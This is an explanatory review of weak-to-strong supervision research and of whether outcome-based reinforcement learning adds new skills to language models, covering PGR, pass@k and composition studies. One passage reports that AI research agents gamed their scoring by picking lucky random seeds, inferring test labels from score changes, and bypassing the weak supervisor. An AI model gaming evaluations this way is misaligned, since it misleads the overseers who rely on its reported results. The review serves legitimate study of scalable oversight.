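# Weak supervision of skills learned by reinforcement learning and of skills learned in pretraining

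## How is recovery from weak labels measured, and why might the origin of a skill matter?

In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model (the student) learns from labels produced by a less capable model (the weak supervisor). Researchers use it to study, on a small scale, a problem they expect to face when people are the weak supervisors. Developers steer AI systems largely through human judgments of their outputs, which works as long as the judges can tell good outputs from bad ones. Nobody can read a million lines of complex code and reliably tell whether it does what the user asked, so people's judgments of it will contain errors. When a small model takes the person's place, the experimenters have the correct answers and can measure how much the errors in its labels reduce the student's performance.

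In most published experiments, the student outperforms its supervisor. The common explanation is that the student already learned the relevant skill in earlier training, much of it on text that people wrote, and the faulty labels merely indicate which skill to apply. Researchers call this elicitation, as opposed to teaching a new skill. But developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which requires no human demonstration of the solution. It is an open question whether weak labels elicit skills learned this way equally well.

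### How a model comes by a skill

Pretraining comes first and uses the most text. A neural network processes a very large collection of documents and adjusts its weights to predict each token (a word or fragment of a word) from the ones before it. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of text. To do so, it has to learn much of what the text is about, including facts, arithmetic, and the rules of chess implied by the notation of recorded games.

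Fine-tuning continues training the base model on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input with the output the developer wants, and training raises the probability of that output. The model learns by imitation, and the labels can come from a person or another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people first compare pairs of answers. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

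Outcome-based reinforcement learning, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the human judge with a check on the final result. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a competition mathematics problem whose answer is a known whole number, each with its own chain of reasoning. A program compares each final number with the known answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, it would run the code against tests. If two attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. In a common version of the method, the training algorithm then adjusts the probability of each attempt in proportion to its reward minus the average, making the two successes more probable (+0.75 each) and the six failures less probable (−0.25 each). The updated model then repeats the process on further problems.

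Nobody shows the model how to solve problems in this loop, and the check doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. The model also has to succeed sometimes, because if all eight attempts fail, none beats the average and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Researchers therefore dispute whether such training adds skills or mainly makes existing ones more reliable.

### The three-model experiment

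*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design that most later work follows. The OpenAI team used base models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, and trained three models for each task. The first, a small model fine-tuned on correct labels, was the weak supervisor. It labeled examples it had not trained on, and the second, a large model fine-tuned on those labels, was the student. The third was another copy of the large model, fine-tuned on correct labels. Its score served as the ceiling, a stand-in for the large model's full ability on the task. The team scored all three against correct answers on a separate test set.

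From the three scores they computed the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

A student that only matches its supervisor has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0, and one that does as well as if it had seen only correct labels has a PGR of 1, or 100%. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) used GPT-2 to supervise Qwen-14B, a model about a hundred times larger, in judging whether proposed answers to school science questions were right. The supervisor scored 64.70%, the student 77.90%, and the ceiling model, trained on correct labels, 93.40%. The student therefore gained 13.20 of a possible 28.70 points, a PGR of 46%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the same pair of models had a PGR of only 4%, because the student gained about one point of a possible 25. A PGR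 therefore applies only to a particular pair of models, task and training method, and it is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

The formula also omits the student's score before training on weak labels. In the chess experiments of Burns and colleagues, some students with very weak supervisors scored lower after training than the same model did without fine-tuning. Such a student can still beat its supervisor and have a positive PGR, even though training on the weak labels made it worse. A companion ratio, the share of the student's own gain, avoids this problem by replacing the supervisor's score with the student's starting score: (weak-to-strong score − starting score) / (ceiling − starting score). The two ratios can differ greatly for a student that was already good at the task.

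The 2023 results differed sharply between kinds of task. On 22 language data sets, which the team converted into two-way classification, students almost always beat their supervisors. According to the paper's summary, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, however, the median recovery was only about 25% before any change of method.

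A modified training objective, the auxiliary confidence loss, raised that median to nearly 80%. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the student to match the weak label, whereas the confidence loss trains it to match a mixture of the weak label and the student's own current answer rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, while the student's answer rounds to true. For the largest students, the student's answer had three quarters of the weight, so the target would be 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, and the student would be trained to keep answering true. The method works when the student's own answers are mostly right, so its success suggests that the student already had most of the competence. It also used some outside information, because the rounding threshold assumed that half the examples in each batch were positive.

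On chess puzzles, where the model had to produce the best move, PGR exceeded 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, fell toward zero with the smallest supervisors, and declined as the student grew for a given supervisor. Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size raised PGR. The unmodified method did worst on reward modeling, the task closest to actual alignment work, in which the model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Students recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Additional training on the text of the answers, without the preference labels, raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

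### Recovery figures from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly looked for better ways of using the weak labels. Lang and colleagues trained the student to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. Where the estimate is high, the student trains on its own answer; elsewhere it trains on a weak label that the method has first adjusted toward the labels of similar questions. Their figures, with Qwen-14B as the student throughout, are these:

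| Task | Supervisor | PGR, plain fine-tuning | PGR, selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | GPT-2 | 46.0% | 64.8% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | GPT-2 | 3.9% | 14.9% |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading questions) | GPT-2 | 21.4% | 35.2% |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 44.8% | 70.8% |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 17.6% | 40.7% |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 21.2% | 44.6% |

The gains are consistent, but unlike plain weak-to-strong training, the method needs correct labels from other data sets to train the student's estimate of its own knowledge. The same experiments show that the confidence loss can be unreliable. With GPT-2 supervising on BoolQ, it produced a PGR of −10.8%, meaning the student was less accurate than its supervisor, which was right only 65% of the time.

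The highest figure comes from research by AI agents. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran experiments and shared results to maximize PGR. The supervisor was a Qwen chat model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen base model with four billion. On a data set of chat preferences, two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 cumulative hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. When the researchers applied the best method to two tasks the agents had not worked on, it reached a PGR of 0.94 in judging mathematical answers and 0.47 in judging code.

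*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives reasons to discount the 0.97. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set effectively served as a validation set. Some agents picked random seeds that happened to score well, or worked out test labels from changes in the score. One agent found that the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct and stopped using the weak supervisor. The researchers disqualified the hacks they detected. They also tried one of the stronger methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

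In the same study, the agents' second method relied heavily on the student's own predictions from before training. It recovered 0.75 of the gap in mathematics, where those predictions were good, but made the student worse in coding, where they were much weaker. A high PGR can therefore reflect a student that already needed little supervision.

### What the student brings to the labels

Burns and colleagues tested this possibility by prompting. On seven of the language tasks, they put five labeled examples in the model's prompt without changing its weights. Small models did poorly, but in the largest models, five correct examples worked about as well as fine-tuning on many tasks. When the five labels came from the weak supervisor, prompting matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels. Five examples cannot teach a model science or reading comprehension, so they must have identified a task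 the model could already do. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally did better than prompting, so prompting alone usually did not elicit all of the model's ability.

The pattern of errors also suggests that the labels were not teaching the task. Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less, whereas if the labels had been teaching the task, the larger students' greater capacity should have led them to reproduce those mistakes more faithfully. However, when the gap between the models was wide, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned to imitate the supervisor's errors. With unlimited weak labels and enough training, one would expect the student to copy the supervisor perfectly, which would give a PGR of zero.

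In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of pretraining. They took 154 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, and trained each on preference labels from a supervisor model of about one billion parameters. Students from the earliest checkpoints, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, failed to beat their supervisor. Later ones did, and the gains then leveled off. Success also correlated with how well a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations without changing the network, could already separate the preferred answers from the others. On one of the two data sets, the probe's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in Pythia's results. Yao, Wang and colleagues tested only judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and they leave mathematical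 reasoning and code to future work.

Their theoretical model explains why a head start might matter. It treats a concept as a direction *v* in a space with *d* dimensions and the student as another direction, *w*, that training rotates toward *v*. A randomly chosen starting direction is nearly perpendicular to *v* when *d* is large, and for the difficult concepts that the authors consider, training from there gets nowhere. Pretraining supplies a better start by finding the strongest pattern in unlabeled data. If that pattern lies close enough to *v*, with an overlap of at least τ, the expected squared distance between student and truth after *T* steps obeys

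E‖*w* − *v*‖² ≤ *r*(2 − 2τ) + (1 − *r*)(7δ*G*/μ + 2φ²/μ²)

apart from terms that vanish as *d* grows. Here *r* starts at 1 and shrinks with every step, δ sets the step size, *G* bounds the noise in the updates, μ measures how strongly training pulls toward the truth, and φ measures the supervisor's bias. The student therefore improves from its starting error toward a floor, and a more biased supervisor means a higher floor.

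Two features of this model limit what we can conclude from it about the origin of a skill. First, a student that starts from random weights fails even with correct labels, so the result shows that a hard concept needs a good starting representation under any supervision. Second, the representation comes from a statistical procedure on unlabeled data, and the mathematics doesn't involve human demonstrations. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) shows, compatibly, that in small two-layer networks, a student whose pretraining has organized its representations by task can learn the supervisor's task efficiently and keep its other abilities. This proof also starts from the student's representations and doesn't involve how people performed the task. Yao and colleagues add that other theoretical work obtains weak-to-strong gains without pretraining, under particular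 assumptions about regularization or architecture.

### The leakage caveat and a test without leakage

The 2023 experiments could not separate the effect of the quality of a student's representation from the effect of its exposure to human performance. Burns and colleagues call this problem pretraining leakage. The GPT-4 family's pretraining data almost certainly contained science questions much like those in the SciQ data set, along with human answers. It also contained chess games, but only those of fairly strong players. A student that has read thousands of good answers may need only a hint to produce one. For a skill beyond the human level, the data would contain no such examples. Burns and colleagues expected such skills to be more "latent", perhaps learned through self-supervised learning or reinforcement learning, and thought they might be harder to elicit. They offered this as an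 intuition and did not test it with reinforcement learning. If it is right, the recovery figures from language tasks overstate how well weak supervision would work on superhuman models.

They ran one experiment that they considered free of leakage. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that correctly names the object in a photograph 56.6% of the time on the ImageNet benchmark. The students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without category labels. They froze these networks and trained only a linear probe on top, using AlexNet's guesses for 40,000 images, then tested it on 10,000 others. With correct labels, the probe reached 63.7% on the smaller network (a ResNet-50) and 74.9% on the larger one (a ViT-B/8). With AlexNet's labels, it reached 60.7% and 64.2%, for PGRs of 57.8% and 41.5%. The larger network gained more over AlexNet (7.6 points,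 against 4.1 for the smaller one), but its PGR is lower because its ceiling is much higher.

These values lie in the same range as the typical result on language tasks, and they show that a student can outdo a weak supervisor at a task without having seen anyone perform it. That counts against the strongest form of the leakage worry. It settles little about reinforcement learning, because DINO learned by self-supervision rather than from rewards. Its objective trains the network to give similar descriptions to different views of the same picture. A network that does this well ends up with representations in which similar objects lie close together, which is what a linear probe needs. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a finished answer. It changes what the model tends to do, but the reward does not require the model to represent what makes one answer better than another in a form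 that a few labels could pick out. It may produce such a representation anyway, but the AlexNet experiment does not test whether it does.

The experiment also lacks a comparison group. Testing whether leakage adds anything to recovery would require a second student that is equally good at recognizing objects but was pretrained with human labels. Finally, people do this task easily, and the students were sorting pictures into human categories.

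### Two readings of the same results

The evidence so far has two possible explanations. The optimistic one is that weak labels suffice because the student represents the task well, regardless of how it learned to. Pretraining on human text would then be one of several ways to get a good representation, and recovery should extend to skills beyond human level as long as the student has mastered them. Burns and colleagues gave the basic argument for this view, which is that a model that can write complicated code should also have some internal grasp of whether the code does what the user asked, so the supervisor only needs to elicit it.

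On the pessimistic reading, weak labels suffice mainly because human data had already taught the student the task. The student has already seen both the questions and good answers to them in that data, so the labels point to something familiar. If so, recovery should shrink for skills that no human text demonstrates. The leakage caveat, from the same paper, is the basic argument for this view.

Under both readings, recovery should improve with pretraining, five examples should do nearly as well as fine-tuning in a large model, and larger students should copy fewer errors. The readings differ in what they predict for a skill that the student has mastered without human examples. Outcome-based reinforcement learning is the most practical way to produce such a skill in a language model. An experiment could therefore compare recovery on a pretrained skill, which the base model already shows at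 a measurable rate, with recovery on an RL-built skill, which a stated test detects after reinforcement learning but not in the base model. Equal recovery would favor the optimistic reading, while a clear shortfall on the RL-built skill would favor the pessimistic one, provided that the supervisors were equally good and the students equally proficient.

How much this question matters in practice depends on how much of a frontier model's training is now outcome-based reinforcement learning, and companies disclose little about that. In its January 2025 report on the R1 models, DeepSeek described one version, R1-Zero, that it trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, rewarding correct final answers and proper formatting. In July 2025, xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" and had extended its verifiable problems from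 mathematics and code to many other domains. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek said that all training after pretraining used more than 10% of the compute used for pretraining. That figure includes training toward human preferences, so outcome-based training accounts for only part of it.

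## Does reinforcement learning give language models skills that pretraining did not?

Experiments on skills that a language model learned by reinforcement learning are possible only if outcome-based reinforcement learning can give the model a skill that its base model lacked. The method clearly creates skill in board games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) started from random play and reached superhuman strength at Go without seeing any human games. A language model, however, starts from a pretrained network that has already processed many worked solutions. If its accuracy on mathematics problems doubles after reinforcement learning, the training may have taught it a new method or only made it use a familiar one more often, and accuracy alone does not distinguish these two cases.

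### Counting what a model can do at least once

Researchers usually use pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, to distinguish new skills from more reliable use of existing ones. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 40% of its attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 95% of its attempts and never solves the second. Its average score at *k* = 1 rises from 21% to 47.5%. But a model that solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* of solving it at least once in *k* independent attempts. With 128 attempts, the base model's chance of solving the second problem is 1 − 0.98^128, or about 92%. Its pass@128 is therefore about 96%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

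In practice, researchers draw *n* samples per problem, with *n* at least as large as *k*, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate how often a random choice of *k* samples would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If two of ten samples are correct and *k* = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five samples, and 56 of them include neither correct answer. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

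Testing at a high k can detect skills that a model rarely shows, though few people would use a model this way, since someone would have to pick the right answer out of 128. If a model has a method that solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has a 1% chance of solving the problem that way at k = 1 but a 72% chance of doing so at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning makes many thousands of attempts, so it can find such a method and train the model to use it more often. If the base model solves as many problems as the trained one at high k, the training has probably made the model use an existing skill more often.

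When k is high, a model can also solve problems by lucky guessing. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly at random would get about 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 tries.

### The case against new skills

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues, a group centered at Tsinghua University, used pass@k to argue that current reinforcement learning does not extend what a base model can do. Their paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after outcome-based training in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a LLaMA-3.1 model with 8 billion, along with versions that other researchers had trained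 on the GSM8K and MATH problem sets with a reward only for correct answers. The programming and visual comparisons started from models that already had some fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model tends to be unstable in those areas. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and produced up to 1,024 answers per problem.

The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models' scores rose faster as k grew and overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. Programming showed the same pattern, and lucky guesses are unlikely to explain it there because a program must pass a full set of tests.

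Before reinforcement learning, the models could already solve almost every problem they solved afterward. The trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 at least once, and the base model solved all 19 plus four more. In a listed range of LiveCodeBench programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed. In a test of only two problems, Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's solutions were about as probable under the base model as the solutions the base model tended to write itself.

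In a controlled run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from a set called Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500, a set of 500 easier problems:

| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
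| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Single-attempt accuracy rose throughout training, but the share of Omni-MATH problems the model could solve given many attempts fell by about five points. As the two-problem example above shows, this can happen because training shifts probability from rare approaches to ones that usually earn a reward. But when the group compared six training algorithms on MATH500, all six trained models scored slightly above the base model at 256 samples. The base model already reaches 96% on that test, which leaves little room to show a difference.

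Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about luck and checked some of the reasoning by hand. They had the 7-billion-parameter base model answer the AIME 2024 problems without any reasoning, and removed 12 problems whose answers it occasionally guessed. From the remaining 18, they selected the problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and read every solution that ended in the right answer. The base model had solved seven such problems. Five had at least one sound solution, and one was ambiguous. The trained model had solved six, four of them with at least one sound solution. The base model therefore solved some hard problems with sound reasoning, but six or seven problems per model are too few to show how much luck contributed to the curves as a whole.

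Their last comparison shows that pass@k can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve. In distillation, a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k, whereas a version trained by reinforcement learning did not. This contrast is only limited evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because R1 is a much larger model that had itself undergone extensive reinforcement learning. The patterns it passed on could have come from its pretraining or from that later training.

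Yue and colleagues attribute the limit to exploration. A language model can write so many texts that random search would almost never earn a reward, so reinforcement learning has to rely on what pretraining has made probable. Attempts that stray far from this are usually nonsense and earn nothing. Yue and colleagues think larger training runs, better exploration, or tasks with many rounds of feedback might remove the limit, and the claim in their title covers only the methods they tested.

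### Sound reasoning and lucky answers

Wen, Liu and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft Research Asia, replied in June 2025 that the crossing curves partly reflect bad scoring. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the chain of thought and the final answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning that Yue and colleagues had also tested. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so they used a smaller model with 8 billion parameters to grade each one several times, and checked some of the grades themselves.

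With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and another competition set, AMC23, because the base model soon found sound solutions too. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest that its training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers was a poor match for physics problems with free-form answers.

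The stricter score therefore weakens the argument based on AIME, where guessing is easy, but leaves the argument based on programming largely intact. The result from this score also depends on one judge model and one trained model. Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand and found sound ones from a base model on the same 2024 competition, but they checked a smaller model and only a handful of problems, so neither result refutes the other.

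Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve reasoning. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning. Those attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest reach it 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.27. Sound attempts average 0.63 above that and unsound ones 0.07 below it, so on average the update makes sound reasoning more probable. The proof requires only that sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning, and that the sample of attempts is large enough. But the theorem describes how training amplifies sound reasoning that the model already produces, so it is compatible with the view that training only raises the rate of an existing skill. The case that training does more than that rests on the gap at 1,024 samples.

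Another possible answer to Yue and colleagues is that the training they studied was too short. ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, reported new reasoning patterns after longer reinforcement learning. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL suggested that earlier runs may have stuck to one subject and stopped before real exploration began, but it also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. AceReason-Nemotron, also from 2025, reported gains in pass@k up to 1,024 samples, with a lasting advantage on recent programming problems. In the table above, tripling the number of steps reduced pass@256, so extra training alone doesn't guarantee that a model can solve a wider range of problems, and the variety of training problems may matter as much.

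Deng (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, tried to widen the search by changing the training prompts. Each prompt paired a mathematics problem with a smaller model's incorrect draft solution to a different problem. The learner, Mathstral-7B, was rewarded only for correctly answering the problem it was given. Despite the title, the smaller model supplied no labels. The test prompts contained no drafts. With 1,024 samples, the model trained with drafts solved 72.6% of AIME 2025 and 71.7% of AIME 2026, compared with 58.4% and 62.7% for the original model. Ordinary reinforcement learning without drafts reached 66.9% and 61.6%. On 13 problems that the original model never solved in 4,096 attempts, the model trained with drafts found the right answer at least once.

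Deng's own audit makes these figures much weaker evidence against the crossing curves. Two AI judges, with some manual review, examined 239 attempts with correct answers, chosen from problems that some of the models solved and others did not, and found wrong reasoning in 231. Only eight of the 174 examined attempts by the new method were valid or nearly so, and they came from three problems. The original model's scores at 1,024 samples are also close to the 64% that uniform guessing would achieve, so with this many samples the test may measure the variety of a model's guesses more than its ability.

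The best single case for new skills is a 2026 problem about counting the divisors of a large number. The original model never found the answer, while the new method found it 74 times in 4,096 attempts, five of them with rigorous reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning found it 157 times, with six attempts judged valid or nearly valid, so the improvement can't be attributed to the mismatched drafts. Even after training, the model solved the problem soundly in only about one attempt in 700 or 800. Deng tested one learner with two random seeds on these competitions, and on AIME 2024 ordinary reinforcement learning did better than the new method at 1,024 samples.

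### Long solutions from solvable steps

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that reinforcement learning can create an ability without teaching any new step, by making a model more reliable at steps it can already perform. They base this on how success rates multiply: if a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, independently, it completes all five only 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). If each step's success rate rises to 70%, the model completes all five 17% of the time.

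They tested the idea with invented notations for four algebraic systems, to limit what a model could recall from pretraining. In one system, each element is three letters in order, and combining two elements means adding the alphabet positions of their matching letters, counting A as 0 and wrapping around after Z. For example, combining A,C,Z with B,B,C gives B,D,B. The researchers trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families only on single operations (12,800 of them), then tested them on 800 problems that required two to five operations in a row. They sampled 128 answers per problem before and after training. Of the problems that a model never solved before training, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% afterward, and the average rate among these was about 60%. Success on whole problems also correlated with the product of the success rates on their steps, with coefficients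 between 0.69 and 0.96.

This answers Yue and colleagues by their own measure, since problems went from no successes in 128 samples to regular success. But whether the starting models lacked the ability depends on how many samples are counted. A chain with a success rate of 0.24% will show no success in 128 attempts about 73% of the time, but at least one success in 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time. Some abilities that seemed new may therefore have been present at rates too low for 128 samples to detect reliably. Most of the starting models were also instruction-tuned, so their failures before reinforcement learning do not directly measure what pretraining had taught. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some single operations they had previously mastered.

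The product rule assumes that the model already knows how to carry a result from one step to the next. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested a case where that may not hold, using problems that chain together calculations in a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements). When the supervised fine-tuning data included two-part chains, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts greatly improved performance. When the data contained no chains, the same reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could do the individual calculations. The paper notes a tension with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan et al., 2025), which found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to compose functions it already knows.

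These results may be compatible if chaining is itself a skill that a model must already have to some degree before rewards can strengthen it. An instruction-tuned model may have learned enough chaining from ordinary arithmetic to handle the invented algebras once its individual steps became reliable. *Select and Improve* controls the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining data, so it can't establish how much prior exposure to chaining a model needs. An experiment that also controlled the pretraining data could vary that exposure directly.

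Two further studies found that composition extends beyond the training examples. One used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, for instance 3 × 7 + 5 = 26. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) drew each solution as a tree of operations. They found that models trained by reinforcement learning could handle more numbers than in training and produce trees of unfamiliar shapes. The models learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained unreliable on some deep, lopsided ones, which suggests that the difficulty of a combination depends on its structure as well as its length.

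*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to one became an input to the other. After training on these two-part problems, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69.4% of three-part problems, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the separate problems. Practice with combinations therefore helps, but the results can't establish that the base model was unable to combine the parts, because both figures are average single-attempt success rates after reinforcement learning.

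### How little has to change

One might expect reinforcement learning to change a model's weights substantially if it taught the model a new method. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested how small the change could be. Its method, TinyLoRA, freezes the model and trains a short list of numbers, which fixed random matrices convert into adjustments to the existing weights. By training 13 numbers (26 bytes), reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Supervised fine-tuning, also training 13 numbers, reached only 83%.

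A 26-byte update seems too small to hold a procedure for solving word problems, but it might hold an instruction to use procedures the model already has. Morris and colleagues offer this as one theory and suggest that the update may simply lead the model to write longer solutions. In another set of their results, with a baseline taken from earlier work, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before reinforcement learning, so part of the 15-point gain may reflect how the test prompts the model and extracts its answers. *Tina* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning with somewhat larger low-rank updates, likewise proposes that such training mainly teaches the form of a good solution.

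The result is less consistent on harder problems. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training 196 numbers produced 87% of the average gain from full training across six mathematics tests. But on AIME 2024, training 196 numbers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 13.3% to 20.0%, while training all its weights raised it to 40.0%. That test has only 30 problems, but the gap is a reason not to conclude from GSM8K that reinforcement learning never needs to store anything. Llama models also needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to perform similarly. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would leave unusually little to learn.

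In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) traced which attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between positions in a text, contribute to solving mathematics problems. Distillation and supervised fine-tuning brought many new heads into use. Reinforcement learning added few and mostly adjusted existing pathways, which fits the contrast Yue and colleagues drew between distillation and reinforcement learning. However, a newly active head is not necessarily useful. When the researchers disabled some of the heads that distillation had added to a 7-billion-parameter model, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. Counting changed components therefore gives only weak evidence about new skills.

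### When to call a skill RL-built

Much of the disagreement comes from using "new" for three different changes. In the letter-wheel task, a model gains a new component skill if it learns to add two letters when no prompt could get it to do so before. It gains a new combination if it could already do each addition but now learns to carry the results through a chain of five. It uses a skill more often if it goes from one correct chain in 200 attempts to one in two. The difference matters for weak supervision because human text may already have contained examples of a skill that only became more frequent, so the worry about leakage remains. If the combination is new, human text may have contained examples of the individual steps but not of the full chain.

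There is strong evidence that reinforcement learning makes models succeed more often at tasks they could already do, and reasonable evidence that it teaches them to combine skills in new ways, though researchers dispute how much practice in combining skills must come first. The evidence that it teaches new component skills is the weakest. Rewards can't reinforce a step that the model never takes, so such a skill would have to arise indirectly, perhaps because training on easier problems makes the first successes on harder ones possible. No amount of sampling can show that a skill was entirely absent before RL, so an RL-built skill has to be defined relative to a stated test.

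A model with a true success rate of *p* on a problem fails all *n* independent attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So if a model never succeeds in *n* samples, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. The bound is 2.3% for 128 samples, 0.29% for 1,024, and 0.07% for 4,096.

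A bound of 2.3% still allows a success rate high enough for reinforcement learning to use. If the true rate were 1% and stayed there, 100,000 attempts at such problems during training would produce about 1,000 successes. The bound also applies to only one problem at a time. Among many problems with a true rate of 1%, about 28% would show no success in 128 attempts, so a researcher who selects problems with no successes will include some that the model can solve. Sampling the selected problems again and counting only the new results would identify many of them.

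A model that never succeeds under one prompt may still succeed under another. When Deng changed only the prompt format, Mathstral-7B's pass@1024 rose from 58.4% to 64.2% on AIME 2025 and fell from 62.7% to 55.5% on AIME 2026. A fair test would try several formats on the base model, include worked examples in some prompts, and allow enough length for a full solution. The worked examples matter because Burns and colleagues showed that five examples can elicit a lot from a large model. Even a model that never produces a solution might recognize one, so its failure to generate an answer does not prove that it lacks an internal representation of what makes an answer correct.

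These points suggest a workable standard for deciding whether reinforcement learning added a skill. A researcher would choose a family of problems whose answers are hard to guess, or score the reasoning too, and draw at least 1,024 fresh samples per problem from the base model under its best prompts. The base model would count as lacking the skill if every sample failed, and the trained model would count as having it if it succeeded in, say, at least 12.5% of attempts, the threshold that Wang and colleagues used. Using problems with invented rules, or problems published after the model's training data ended, would make it less likely that pretraining had supplied the answers.

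The researcher would also test the steps separately to identify which kind of change occurred. If the base model's success rate on whole problems is close to the product of its success rates on the steps, and training raises both, then better steps explain the gain. If the steps were already reliable but the whole chain failed far more often than that product predicts, training has probably taught the model to combine them. Training has taught a new component skill only if one of the steps itself passes the test for absence. The researcher could also fine-tune the base model on a handful of examples or train a very small update. If either produces the skill at once, the base model probably had most of it already, and the change is better described as elicitation than as learning.

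## How much of the gain from reinforcement learning can a weaker model's worked solutions recover?

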